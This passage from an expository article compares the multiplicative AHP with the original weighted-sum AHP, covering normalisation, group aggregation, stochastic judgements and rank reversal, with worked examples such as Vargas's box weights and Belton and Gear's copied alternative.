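| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 0.357 | 0.300 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.400 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.357 | 0.300 |

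Each source brings in 14 in total, so the normalised scores of A are 1/14 for sales and 9/14 for repairs. Each source accounts for half of the businesses' total earnings of 28, so each criterion has a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum gives A a score of 0.5 × 1/14 + 0.5 × 9/14 = 10/28, which is its share of total earnings. The same holds for B and C.

The weighted product ranks B first, although B earns the least. On a logarithmic scale, B's product leads A's by ln(4/3), or 0.29. Adding instead of multiplying raises A by ln(5/3), or 0.51, and does nothing for B, so the order reverses. (The variance formula gives 0.60 for A, because it overshoots when scores are this uneven.)

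For an owner who cares only about total earnings, the product is wrong whatever the exponents. A and C earn the same total, so they should tie, which requires equal exponents for sales and repairs. With equal exponents $c$, A and C get $9^c$ and B gets $16^c$, which is larger for any positive $c$.

### Vargas's counterexample

Luis Vargas used an example of this kind in 1997 to argue that the multiplicative AHP is invalid. He was commenting on *Power relations and group aggregation in the Multiplicative AHP and SMART* (1997), by Barzilai and Lootsma. *AHP Answers to Problems with Known Composite Values* (Wedley, 2001) reproduces the data. In the example, three boxes contain the parts of four objects, and the task is to find the relative weights of the assembled objects.

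| Weight in pounds | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| Object 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| All objects | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The boxes serve as criteria, with weights of 10/70, 20/70 and 40/70. The weighted sum reproduces the true shares: 0.243, 0.286, 0.243 and 0.229. The weighted product with the same criterion weights gives 0.248, 0.296, 0.235 and 0.221. The product makes object 1 about 5% heavier than object 3, although both weigh 17 pounds.

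No share is off by more than about 0.01, and the heaviest and lightest objects keep their places, so these data do less damage to the product than the three businesses do. But the inputs are exact, so the error comes entirely from the rule. For a total $T$ with parts $x_i$, a small change obeys

$$\frac{dT}{T}=\sum_i\frac{x_i}{T}\,\frac{dx_i}{x_i},$$

so the right exponent for each box is its share of the object's weight. Box 1 holds 6% of object 1 and 25% of object 4, but the product uses an exponent of 1/7 for both.

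Saaty and Vargas make the same point with three houses. The prices are 200, 300 and 500 thousand dollars, and the remodelling costs are 150, 50 and 100 thousand. The first two houses both cost 350 thousand in total, so they should tie, but the weighted product gives them different shares of the total cost, 0.256 and 0.272.

### Whether the amounts are separate criteria

A supporter of the product can reply that sales and repairs are both earnings, so the analyst should add them first and enter the total under a single criterion, which avoids the distortion.

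People on Saaty's side have made much the same argument. Wedley reports that critics objected to his own earlier examples with known answers, a car purchase and distances from Singapore, because those problems could be reduced to a single criterion. Saaty and Vargas merge price and remodelling cost into one economic criterion before they compare it with the size and style of the houses.

This reply convincingly shows that the examples are a limited test. Nobody can look up the correct total of price and style, so a rule's success with pounds or dollars is little evidence that it combines different kinds of merit correctly. The sum also succeeds in these examples only because the criterion weights come from the column totals. Saaty and colleagues insist that the analyst cannot freely choose the weights once the alternatives are measured in a common unit. For criteria without a common unit,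 Saaty and Vargas derive importance from the goal instead, and then nothing guarantees that the weights fit the scores.

The examples still matter in practice, because a car buyer might list purchase price, fuel and insurance as three criteria. The weighted product would then depend on how a car's total cost is split among them, even if the buyer cares only about the total. Users of the multiplicative AHP therefore have to look for amounts that add up and merge them before making any comparisons.

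Saaty and Vargas also object that the product assumes consistent judgements. This is mistaken, since one can multiply scores from an inconsistent matrix as easily as add them. They are right that the product does not fit the Analytic Network Process, Saaty's generalisation of the AHP to problems in which criteria and alternatives depend on each other. Its calculations rely on matrix multiplication, which involves adding products. That is a good reason to use the sum in a network, but it does not apply to a choice among three cars.

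### How normalisation changes the weighted sum

The scores under a criterion have no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one. The original AHP usually makes the scores add up to 1. In its *ideal mode*, the best alternative under each criterion gets a score of 1 and the others get fractions of it. *Aggregation in the analytic hierarchy process* (Krejčí and Stoklasa, 2018) shows that this choice can change the ranking under a weighted sum but not under a weighted product, and recommends the product partly for this reason.

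Vargas's own data illustrate the problem. In the table, the criterion weights stay at 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and only the unit of the scores changes.

| Rule and unit | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.243 | 0.286 | 0.243 | 0.229 |
| Sum, scores add up to 1 | 0.243 | 0.286 | 0.243 | 0.229 |
| Sum, best object scores 1 | 0.243 | 0.291 | 0.236 | 0.230 |
| Sum, object 4 scores 1 | 0.266 | 0.262 | 0.290 | 0.182 |
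| Product, any unit | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.235 | 0.221 |

With object 4 as the unit, the weighted sum ranks the heaviest object third. Object 4 has only 2 pounds in box 2, so using it as the unit makes the scores for that box large and inflates the box's influence on the sum. In a weighted product, changing the unit multiplies every alternative's final score by the same constant, so the ratios between the scores stay the same.

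The ideal mode also fails to reproduce the true shares, so by Vargas's test it would be as invalid as the multiplicative AHP. That is awkward for Saaty and colleagues, who write that all the AHP software they know of implements the ideal mode. Wedley accepts this and rejects the ideal mode unless the analyst changes the questions about criterion weights so that the weights match the unit. If object 4 is the unit, the weights must be the shares of its own weight in the three boxes, which are 4/16, 2/16 and 10/16. The sum then recovers the true shares.

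So the dependence on normalisation is harmless when the criterion weights refer to the right unit. In Vargas's example the analyst can calculate these weights, but in most decisions they come from a direct question about importance that does not specify a unit. Combining the scores by a product instead of a sum removes the unit from the calculation.

Wu and Cui propose a related requirement, *symmetric dominance*. One alternative should rank above another if it is twice as good under one criterion, the other is twice as good under a less important criterion, and they tie on the rest. In their example, three criteria have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the alternatives score (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (8, 1, 8). The weighted sum violates the requirement by giving the first alternative 0.163 and the second 0.176, because the third alternative's 8 under the first criterion shrinks the first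 alternative's normalised lead over the second there. The weighted product always satisfies the requirement.

However, symmetric dominance assumes that equal ratios should offset each other. If the scores in this example were pounds, the first two alternatives would both weigh 4 pounds and should tie. With criterion weights taken from the column totals, 11 : 4 : 10, the sum makes them tie, while symmetric dominance requires the first to be heavier. Wu and Cui rightly say that it is too early to call a rule invalid for failing their criteria.

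### The product as a sum of grades

SMART, the direct-rating method in REMBRANDT, combines the criteria in a way that looks different. It takes a weighted average of the grades, which usually run from 4 to 10. For Lootsma, one grade point is a factor of 2 in subjective value, so a grade of $y_{ij}$ corresponds to a score of $2^{y_{ij}}$. Then

$$\log_2 P_j=\log_2\prod_i\bigl(2^{y_{ij}}\bigr)^{c_i}=\sum_i c_i\,y_{ij}.$$

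The right-hand side is SMART's final grade. The logarithm preserves order, so the two methods rank the alternatives identically if they use the same grades and criterion weights. In Lootsma's calculation for nine possible sites for a nuclear power plant, the best site has a final grade of 8.66 and the next two have 8.04. The difference of 0.62 corresponds to a ratio of $2^{0.62}$, or 1.54, between their multiplicative scores of 21.1 and 13.7.

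The equality is only arithmetical. If someone grades the alternatives directly and later compares them in pairs, the two sets of answers may not match, and the rankings can then differ. Agreement after separate questioning is therefore some evidence that the judgements are stable. It is not evidence of this if the analyst merely converted the grades into ratios, because the conversion guarantees agreement.

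The word "multiplicative" is therefore somewhat misleading. It describes the form of the program's scores, but the ranking comes from a weighted sum of gradation steps, which correspond to logarithms of the ratios. When price and reliability are equally important, car A ties with car B because its two-step lead on reliability cancels its two-step deficit on price. The original AHP adds the ratios rather than their logarithms, and the average of 4 and 1/4 is well above 1.

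Choo and Wedley point out that the conversion also works in the other direction, since the exponential of any weighted sum is a weighted product of exponentials. Neither form is more fundamental. The product favours even scores when one measures merit in ratios, but is neutral when one measures it in steps.

This gives a reasonable basis for choosing between a sum and a product. Amounts in pounds or euros can be added directly, so it would be wrong to add their logarithms instead. A verbal answer such as "somewhat better" is not an amount, but if people judge differences in preference, as the experiments that Lootsma cites suggest, it is natural to add the steps, which the weighted product does. This also requires a step to mean as much at one end of the range as at the other, which Lootsma assumes.

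Choo and Wedley nevertheless prefer the weighted sum of the original scores, because each term $c_i s_{ij}$ is the part of the final score that criterion $i$ contributes, whereas a factor in a product is not a part of the final score. They acknowledge that the logarithmic form restores such parts, but think it too complicated for decision makers. This may be true of logarithms, but people know grades from school.

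They also object to how equal scores cancel. Suppose two criteria have weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

| Scores | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| (8, 1) | 2.75 | 1.68 |
| (1, 6) | 4.75 | 3.83 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two alternatives tie under the first criterion, and so do the last two. Under the product, the better alternative in each pair is 3.83 times as good as the other, whether the shared score is 8 or 1. Under the sum, the ratio is 2.36 when the shared score is 8 and 4.75 when it is 1. Choo and Wedley find it illogical that a difference as large as 8 against 1 should have no effect on the product's ratios. But equal scores also cancel in a sum when the final scores are compared by their difference, which is 3.75 in both pairs. The objection therefore applies only when the ratios of the final scores matter, for example in dividing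 a budget.

### When a compromise wins

Ishizaka and colleagues designed their study of the engineer, the seller and the middling candidate partly to check an observation in *On multiplicative priority rating methods for the AHP*, that the weighted sum overrates extreme alternatives. They examined all 12,650 combinations of judgements in which the middling candidate fell between the other two on both skills, the judgement between the extremes was stronger than those between neighbours, and the consistency ratio was below 0.10. The table shows how often the middling candidate came first on the logarithmic scale they proposed and on six established scales.

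| Scale | Wins with weighted sum | Wins with weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (factor 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Power | 0 | 129 |
| Saaty's 1–9 | 84 | 4,904 |
| Logarithmic | 444 | 6,745 |
| Square root | 845 | 6,197 |
| Inverse linear | 1,179 | 4,021 |
| Balanced | 1,213 | 5,828 |

For comparison, they counted how often the compromise would win under several models from consumer theory. If the employer values only the total of the two skills, the compromise wins in 225 to 729 cases, depending on how the judgements translate into amounts of skill. If the employer values the product of the skills, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas utility function, it wins in 2,379 cases. If only the weaker skill counts, the compromise wins in all 12,650 cases.

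They conclude that the original AHP penalises balanced candidates and that the multiplicative rule treats them fairly. But the theory's answers range from 2% to 100%, so it cannot establish how often a compromise should win. The Cobb–Douglas function with equal exponents is also the weighted product, so the two would always give the same winner if the judgements were perfectly consistent. This benchmark therefore cannot serve as an independent test of the product.

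The weighted sum gives the compromise few wins because, on the 1–9 and geometric scales, the smallest lead one candidate can have over another is a factor of 2. If the judgements are consistent, the compromise then has less than a third of the total score for each skill, because the specialist has at least twice as much and the third candidate has some too. To come first with equal weights, it would need more than a third on average. Its 84 wins on the 1–9 scale must therefore come from inconsistent judgements. The scales on which the compromise does better with a sum have a smaller first step, such as 1.22 on the balanced scale.

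Some of the weighted-product figures cannot be right as a comparison of scales. The 1–9, power and square-root scales differ only by an exponent, so with a weighted product the compromise should win equally often on all three, given the same judgements. Its win counts are instead 4,904, 129 and 6,197. Perhaps a different set of judgements passed the consistency test on each scale.

The single win on the geometric scale is harder to explain. Suppose the engineer is one step better than the compromise at engineering, and the compromise is three steps better than the seller, with the reverse for sales. The engineer, the compromise and the seller then score 16, 8 and 1 for engineering and 1, 8 and 16 for sales. These judgements are consistent, and the products are 16, 64 and 16, so the compromise wins. Many similar cases exist, so the study is not good evidence that Lootsma's scale rules out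 compromises when the analyst multiplies.

One of its examples shows the difference between the rules. An all-rounder, who is very good at both skills but slightly behind a specialist in each, scores 0.290 for both. Each of the two specialists scores 0.655 for one skill and 0.055 for the other. With equal weights, the sum gives each specialist 0.355 and puts the all-rounder last. The all-rounder can't come first under any other weights either, because one specialist always has at least 0.355. The product puts the all-rounder first as long as neither skill has more than about two thirds of the weight.

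The product has a similar limit on the logarithmic scale. If business B earned 2.9 from each source instead of 4, its geometric mean would be 2.9 with any weights. A and C both reach 3 with equal weights, and one of them exceeds 3 with any other weights. Car B is exactly halfway between A and C in steps on both criteria, so it can tie for first place but never win outright.

### The order of calculation

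An analyst can derive scores from each comparison matrix and then combine them, or first combine the matrices entry by entry and then derive a single set of weights from the result. Barzilai reports that the two orders can give different answers when the eigenvector is used with a weighted sum, but always give the same answer when row geometric means are used with a weighted product.

The reason for the second result is that both steps only multiply and take powers. If $a_{jk}^{(i)}$ is the entry for alternatives $j$ and $k$ under criterion $i$,

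$$\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}\prod_i \bigl(a_{jk}^{(i)}\bigr)^{c_i}\Bigr)^{1/n}=\prod_i\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n}a_{jk}^{(i)}\Bigr)^{c_i/n}.$$

The left side combines the matrices first, and the right side derives the scores first.

The car buyer's judgements on Saaty's scale show how sums can go wrong. With price and reliability equally important, the usual order of calculation gives A, B and C final scores of 0.371, 0.258 and 0.371. If the analyst averages the two matrices first, the entries for A over C and C over A are both (5 + 1/5)/2 = 2.6, which would make each car 2.6 times as good as the other. The eigenvector of this averaged matrix gives scores of 0.353, 0.295 and 0.353. The ranking happens to stay the same, but B's score rises by about a seventh.

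A defender of the original AHP can answer that Saaty prescribes one order, deriving the scores before combining them, so the method has only one result. Averaging the ratios first also breaks his reciprocity axiom, which is a good reason not to do it. Barzilai replies that nothing intrinsic favours either order. For a single decision maker the objection to the original AHP is fairly weak, since few people would want to combine the matrices before deriving any scores.

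Krejčí and Stoklasa describe three ways of merging the separate matrices into one consistent overall matrix and prove that they are equivalent. For it not to matter whether weights are derived before or after the matrices are combined, both steps must use Lootsma's methods. Replacing the sum with a product is not enough, because with four or more alternatives the eigenvector of a matrix of geometric means can differ from the geometric mean of the separate eigenvectors.

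## Combining the judgements of a group

When several people judge the same alternatives, the analyst can combine their answers at two points. The analyst can *pool judgements* by merging the answers to each question into one comparison matrix for the group and deriving scores from it. The analyst can also *pool priorities* ("priorities" is Saaty's word for weights and scores) by calculating each member's final scores and then averaging them. A single decision maker has little reason to merge matrices before deriving weights, but a group may have good reasons for either method.

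### Averaging ratios

Suppose one member says that A is 8 times as good as B, and another says that B is twice as good as A. Arithmetic means would make each alternative better than the other, as they did for the car buyer's two matrices. The geometric means are 2 for A over B and 1/2 for B over A, which are reciprocals, as they should be.

In 1983 János Aczél and Saaty considered means that transform the numbers, average them and transform the result back. They proved that only the geometric mean keeps the pooled matrix reciprocal and also doubles the pooled ratio when every member's ratio doubles. On Lootsma's natural scale, taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the members' gradation indices. Here the indices are 3 and −1, and their average of 1 stands for a ratio of 2.

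The original AHP pools judgements in the same way but then differs by applying the eigenvector method and the weighted sum to the pooled matrices. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that, with row geometric means, the two routes give the same weights under a single criterion.

### Power coefficients

Some members of a group may count for more than others. In *Power relations and group aggregation in the Multiplicative AHP and SMART*, Barzilai and Lootsma give each member $d$ a *power coefficient* $p_d$, with the coefficients adding up to one, and put it into the logarithmic least squares fit:

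$$\sum_{j<k}\;\sum_{d\in D_{jk}}p_d\left(\ln r_{jkd}-\ln v_j+\ln v_k\right)^2 .$$

Here $r_{jkd}$ is member $d$'s ratio for $j$ over $k$, and $D_{jk}$ is the set of members who judged that pair. Members can therefore skip pairs they know little about. If everyone judges every pair, the solution is again a geometric mean, now over members as well as over the row:

$$v_j=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{d}r_{jkd}^{\,p_d/n}.$$

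The coefficients may come from population, national product or seats in a parliament. Where no such figure exists, Barzilai and Lootsma would compare the members verbally and code the answers on the √2 scale, where "vastly more powerful" is coded as 16. They justify this with the same trade-off as for criteria, in which two members have equally strong but opposite preferences and their joint preference reveals their relative power. This is harder to apply to people than to criteria, because the joint preference is what the method is supposed to calculate. Barzilai and Lootsma concede that it is unclear whether the fit describes a plausible outcome of a real power struggle.

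Weighting the participants can also meet political opposition. Lootsma and his colleagues once proposed to a directorate of the European Commission that participants be weighted by their countries' population or national product. The Commission rejected the idea immediately.

Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, let the members assess one another instead. Each member's opinion of everyone's importance forms a column of a matrix $M$, and the group's weights are the vector $w$ that satisfies $w=Mw$. Averaging the members' opinions with these weights therefore gives the same weights again. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that this method assumes a member deserves the same influence over the choice of weights as over the choice of alternatives.

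### Two people and two criteria

Vera and Tom have equal power and are choosing between house A and house B by location and style. Vera finds A's location somewhat better and B's style much better. Tom thinks the reverse. The table gives A's lead in steps of the gradation index.

| A's lead over B | Vera | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Style | −6 | 2 | −2 |
| Overall, both criteria weighted 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
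| Overall, each person's own weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If both consider the criteria equally important, the order of calculation makes no difference. Averaging over the two people first gives −2 for each criterion, averaging over the criteria first gives −2 for each person, and either way the group's result is −2. In general, if $\delta_{id}$ is A's lead under criterion $i$ in member $d$'s opinion, the group's lead is $\sum_i\sum_d c_i\,p_d\,\delta_{id}$, and the terms can be added in any order. Barzilai and Lootsma prove the result for criterion weights that the whole group has accepted.

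Now suppose that Vera considers location definitely more important than style, and Tom considers style definitely more important than location. On the √2 scale this is a ratio of 4, so Vera's weights for location and style are 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom's are 0.2 and 0.8. A's overall lead is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 steps for both Vera and Tom, so pooling their priorities favours A. But if the analyst pools their judgements, the geometric mean of 4 and 1/4 is 1, which makes the criteria equally important, and B wins by two steps, a ratio of 4.

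The routes differ because Vera and Tom each give most weight to the criterion on which they prefer A, and averaging weights and leads separately loses this connection. If the pooled criterion weights $\bar c_i$ are the averages of the members' weights, as they are here, the gap between the two results is

$$\sum_i\sum_d p_d\,(c_{id}-\bar c_i)(\delta_{id}-\bar\delta_i),$$

where $\bar\delta_i$ is the group's average lead under criterion $i$. For the two houses this is 2.4 steps, the difference between 0.4 and −2.

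### When everyone prefers the losing alternative

Vera and Tom both prefer A, but pooling their judgements selects B. This violates the *Pareto principle* of social choice theory, which requires a group to prefer A to B if every member does. Ramanathan and Ganesh raised this objection to pooling judgements in the AHP, using an example with five criteria and three alternatives. They recommend taking a weighted arithmetic mean of the members' priorities instead.

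Forman and Peniwati reproduce the problem with three people, two alternatives and three equally important criteria. Under the first criterion, two people judge A2 twice as good as A1, but the third judges A1 to be 99 times as good as A2. The geometric mean of their judgements makes A1 2.91 times as good as A2. The second criterion gives the same result, with a different person as the outlier. Under the third criterion, all three judge A2 nine times as good as A1. With the original AHP's weighted sum, A2 scores higher than A1 for each person, by 0.74 to 0.26 for one and by 0.53 to 0.47 for the other two. But the pooled judgements put A1 ahead, by 0.53 to 0.47.

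The weighted sum causes this failure. In the house example the cause was differing criterion weights, but here all three people use the same weights. In the multiplicative AHP, the two people with an extreme judgement would each rank A1 first, so there would be no unanimous preference to violate. More generally, when members agree on the criterion weights, the group's logarithmic lead is a weighted average of the members' leads, so it is positive if all of theirs are. The multiplicative AHP therefore violates unanimity only when members weight the criteria differently.

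Forman and Peniwati answer that the right method depends on the kind of group. If the members give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group becomes a new "individual", and the Pareto principle is irrelevant. If they act in their own right and have different values, the analyst should combine their priorities with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Both means preserve unanimity, because if every member scores A above B, A's scores have a larger sum and a larger product than B's.

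For members with separate values, this answer is largely a concession to the objection, because the recommended method is the same as Ramanathan and Ganesh's. For a group that acts as one, the answer only rewords the problem, because calling Vera and Tom a new individual does not explain why that individual should buy the house neither of them prefers.

A better defence applies if their judgements are estimates of something they could both be wrong about. Vera prefers A only because of a view about location that Tom strongly disputes, and Tom prefers A only because of a view about style that Vera disputes. If both accepted the pooled estimates, B would lead by two steps on each criterion, so both would choose B whatever the criterion weights. Their agreement on A would then be based on mistakes that pooling corrects. This defence suits a panel estimating the safety of a design, but not a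 couple with different tastes in houses, who have no reason to adopt the average taste.

Van Den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the violation to the way the analyst models the group's decision process, and on this basis question whether the Pareto principle is legitimate. Their diagnosis fits the house example, where the violation disappears if Vera and Tom first agree on the weights. But it does not count against the principle, which assumes nothing about how the group reaches its decision. They also propose a procedure with geometric means that satisfies all the axioms in the dispute. For unanimity alone, it is enough to take the geometric mean of the members' final scores, each calculated with that member's own criterion weights, so the objection applies to pooling judgements rather than to geometric means.

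A procedure that preserves unanimity about one choice may still be inadequate when a group has to settle several issues together. Chwolka and Raith (2001) show that procedures designed for a single issue generally miss agreements that would be better for everyone in such cases, and they propose a weighted arithmetic mean instead.

### The eigenvector in groups

With the eigenvector, pooling judgements can reverse a preference that everyone in the group shares, even under a single criterion, where there are no criterion weights or weighted sums. Pérez and Mokotoff published an example in 2016 with two people and five alternatives. As Bozóki and Csató report it, both people's eigenvectors give the first alternative 23.06% of the weight and the second 22.43%. The eigenvector of the pooled matrix gives them 22.69% and 23.12%, so the group prefers the second. The row geometric mean gives the two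 alternatives equal weight in all three matrices.

Csató (2017), in *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, traces the problem to right-left asymmetry, the eigenvector's dependence on whether one asks which alternative is better or which is worse. Csató uses this matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
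| **3** | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 9 |
| **4** | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1 |

The eigenvector gives alternative 2 a weight of 0.350 and alternative 1 a weight of 0.324. Suppose a second person holds exactly the opposite opinion on every pair. The eigenvector also ranks 2 above 1 for that person, with weights of 0.091 and 0.089, although one would expect opposite opinions to reverse the ranking. When the two matrices are pooled, the judgements cancel and every entry is 1, so the alternatives tie even though both people rank 2 above 1. If both people's ratio of 1 to 2 were slightly higher, the group would rank 1 above 2 while each person still ranked 2 above 1.

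The consistency ratio is only 0.06, so Saaty's test does not prevent the problem. The problem requires at least four alternatives, because the eigenvector and the geometric mean give the same weights for three. According to Bozóki and Csató, nobody has yet studied how often it happens. The margins in these examples are small.

Csató (2017), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, turns the requirement into an axiom called *aggregation invariance*. If $i$ ranks at least as high as $j$ in every member's matrix, it must also do so in the pooled matrix, and it must rank strictly higher there if it does in at least one member's matrix. Csató proves that the row geometric mean gives the only ranking that satisfies this axiom, does not depend on how the alternatives are labelled and, when two alternatives are tied, puts one ahead if its direct comparison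 with the other improves.

This result is awkward for Saaty, because he helped to justify the pooling rule that the axiom uses. A user of the eigenvector can still avoid the violation by pooling priorities, but this gives up the single group matrix that Forman and Peniwati recommend for groups acting as one.

### Judgements as random variables

Pooling averages the members' answers and discards information about how far they disagreed. Van den Honert (1996), in *The Effect of Uncertain Pairwise Comparative Judgements in the Multiplicative AHP*, keeps some of this information by treating each gradation index as a random variable. The model first describes one unsure person, who may hesitate between two labels, answer differently on different occasions, or be choosing an investment whose merit depends on future interest rates.

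The criterion weights $c_i$ stay fixed. The logarithm of alternative $j$'s unnormalised final score is then a weighted sum of random indices:

$$\ln f_j=\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i c_i\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_{ijk}.$$

This sum is approximately normal when it has many terms, even if the separate indices are not, by a version of the central limit theorem. The scores are therefore approximately lognormal. To find the mean and variance of an index, the analyst asks the person for the lowest and highest values they would consider, then takes the midpoint as the mean and a quarter of the range as the standard deviation. Correlations between the answers are much harder to obtain, and Van den Honert warns that ignoring them is likely to make the scores look too certain.

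The difference $D=\ln f_j-\ln f_k$ is also approximately normal, so the probability that $j$ ranks above $k$ is

$$P(D>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_D}{\sigma_D}\right),$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of $D$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Van den Honert takes a measure of instability from *Stochastic judgments in the AHP*, by Stam and Duarte Silva, who studied the same question for the original AHP. If $p$ is the probability above, the measure is $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two independent draws put the alternatives in different orders. It runs from 0 to 0.5. To judge the stability of the whole ranking, Van den Honert multiplies such figures over all pairs as if they were independent, which is only a rough guide because the pairs share alternatives.

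Van Den Honert (1998), in *Stochastic group preference modelling in the multiplicative AHP*, gives the group's judgements a probability distribution and treats the chance that the ranking will reverse as information about consensus. Ramanathan (1996), in *Group Decision Making Using Multiplicative AHP*, works through an example with four members, four alternatives and one criterion, treating the members' answers as a sample from such a distribution. Their answers comparing alternatives 1 and 2 are −0.25, 0, 1 and 0.75 steps, where positive values favour alternative 1. The 90% intervals for the two scores, 2.13 to 4.46 and 1.84 to 3.08, overlap. Ramanathan narrows the intervals until they just stop overlapping and reports 49% confidence that the order will not reverse.

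The mean lead is 0.375 steps and the standard deviation of the four leads is 0.595, so the formula for $D$ gives a probability of 0.74 that alternative 1 ranks higher. Overlap between the two scores' intervals is a poor guide to this probability, because the scores share a comparison and the members' answers are correlated. Wrongly assuming that the answers are independent would raise the probability to 0.80.

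The 0.74 estimates how likely a member of such a group is to prefer alternative 1, so it is a sensible measure of consensus. The probability that the group's average favours alternative 1 is higher, about 0.90 under the same normal model, because the average of four members varies only half as much as a single member's opinion.

*Stochastic pairwise comparative judgements and direct ratings of alternatives* (Van Den Honert, 1998) extends the approach to both halves of REMBRANDT, including the direct grades in SMART. The fixed criterion weights in the 1996 model are a serious restriction, since people are often less sure about the importance of the criteria than about the alternatives. Ramanathan noted in 1996 that no method yet handled both kinds of uncertainty together.

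Barfod, van den Honert and Salling (2016), in *Modeling Group Perceptions Using Stochastic Simulation*, also vary the progression factors at random, and interpret overlapping score intervals as possible rank reversals. This interpretation can mislead when applied to the alternatives' factor. If each draw applies the same factor to all the alternatives, their order stays the same by Lootsma's theorem, however much the intervals overlap. Of the two factors, only the one for criteria can change the order.

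## Adding, removing or copying an alternative

The procedures described so far assume a fixed list of alternatives, but the list often changes while people are still deciding. A dealer may offer the car buyer a fourth car, or sell one of the three. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in which the original AHP moves the leading alternative to second place after the analyst adds an exact copy of it. People have argued about this effect, called *rank reversal*, ever since. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 articles on the subject, 99 of which concern the AHP.

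### A copy of the leading alternative

In Belton and Gear's example, three criteria are equally important and all the judgements are consistent. The table gives the raw scores and the final scores under both rules, before and after the analyst adds D, a copy of B.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Sum, without D | Sum, with D | Product, without D | Product, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
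| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 | 0.439 | 0.301 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.456 | 0.313 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.289 | | 0.313 |
| Total without D | 11 | 11 | 18 | | | | |
| Total with D | 20 | 12 | 27 | | | | |

With the weighted sum, B leads A until D arrives and then falls well behind, although nobody has changed a judgement about A and B. The column totals cause the reversal. The original AHP divides each raw score by the total $T_i$ of its column, so A's lead over B is

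$$\frac13\left(\frac{1-9}{T_1}+\frac{9-1}{T_2}+\frac{8-9}{T_3}\right).$$

With totals of 11, 11 and 18, the first two terms cancel and B leads by 0.019. Adding D raises the first total by 9 but the second by only 1. This shrinks B's 8-point advantage under criterion 1 much more than A's 8-point advantage under criterion 2, so A now leads by 0.077.

The weighted product gives A and B the ratio

$$\left(\frac19\times\frac91\times\frac89\right)^{1/3}=\left(\frac89\right)^{1/3}\approx0.96$$

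with or without D. The newcomer lowers the normalised scores of A, B and C by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

### Which pairs can change places, and how often

Adding D reduces the normalised scores of the old alternatives to 55% of their former size under criterion 1, 92% under criterion 2 and 67% under criterion 3. For A and B, this has the same effect as a change in the criterion weights. *An Infeasibility Condition for Rank Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025) generalises this. A newcomer can shrink the old scores under each criterion by any proportion, depending on how well it scores there, so it can shift the effective weights in any direction. Some newcomer can therefore reverse the ranking of two alternatives if each beats the other under at least one criterion, but none can if one of them is at least as good under every criterion.

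The result explains why reversals appear in some applications and not in others, but it rules them out only for pairs that are easy to rank without a method. On the other hand, the theorem allows added alternatives to have arbitrarily extreme scores, which the 1–9 scale would rule out, so a pair that could change places in theory may be fairly safe in practice.

Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, in *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, used simulation to estimate how often the order changes. They drew whole-number scores from 1 to 9 at random for four alternatives under five criteria, removed one alternative, and checked whether the other three kept their order. Over 100,000 repetitions, the order changed in about 23% of the cases with nearly equal criterion weights. Changes became less frequent as the weight was concentrated on fewer criteria. The frequency is zero when one criterion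 has all the weight, because consistent judgements under a single criterion keep the remaining alternatives in the same order.

They also tried a family of rules between the product and the sum, the power mean

$$\Bigl(\sum_i c_i\,s_{ij}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

which is the weighted sum at $p=1$ and approaches the weighted product as $p$ approaches zero. Reversals were very rare near zero and became steadily more frequent as $p$ rose.

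According to Aires and Ferreira, Saaty and some others hold that reversals do not occur often. A rate of 23% is hard to reconcile with that view, although it includes any change in the order of the three remaining alternatives, not only a change in first place. It is also unclear whether using random scores makes the figure too high or too low. Real alternatives may differ less than random ones, which would make reversals rarer, but a shortlist rarely contains an alternative that is poor under every criterion, so close overall scores may be more common.

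The order changed less often for groups of five whose judgements were pooled by geometric means. Fedrizzi and his colleagues suggest that consensus makes reversals less likely, but their simulated members had no opinions in common, so consensus can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that pooling averages out extreme scores, and the sum behaves more like the product when the scores are close together.

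### Whether a newcomer may change the order

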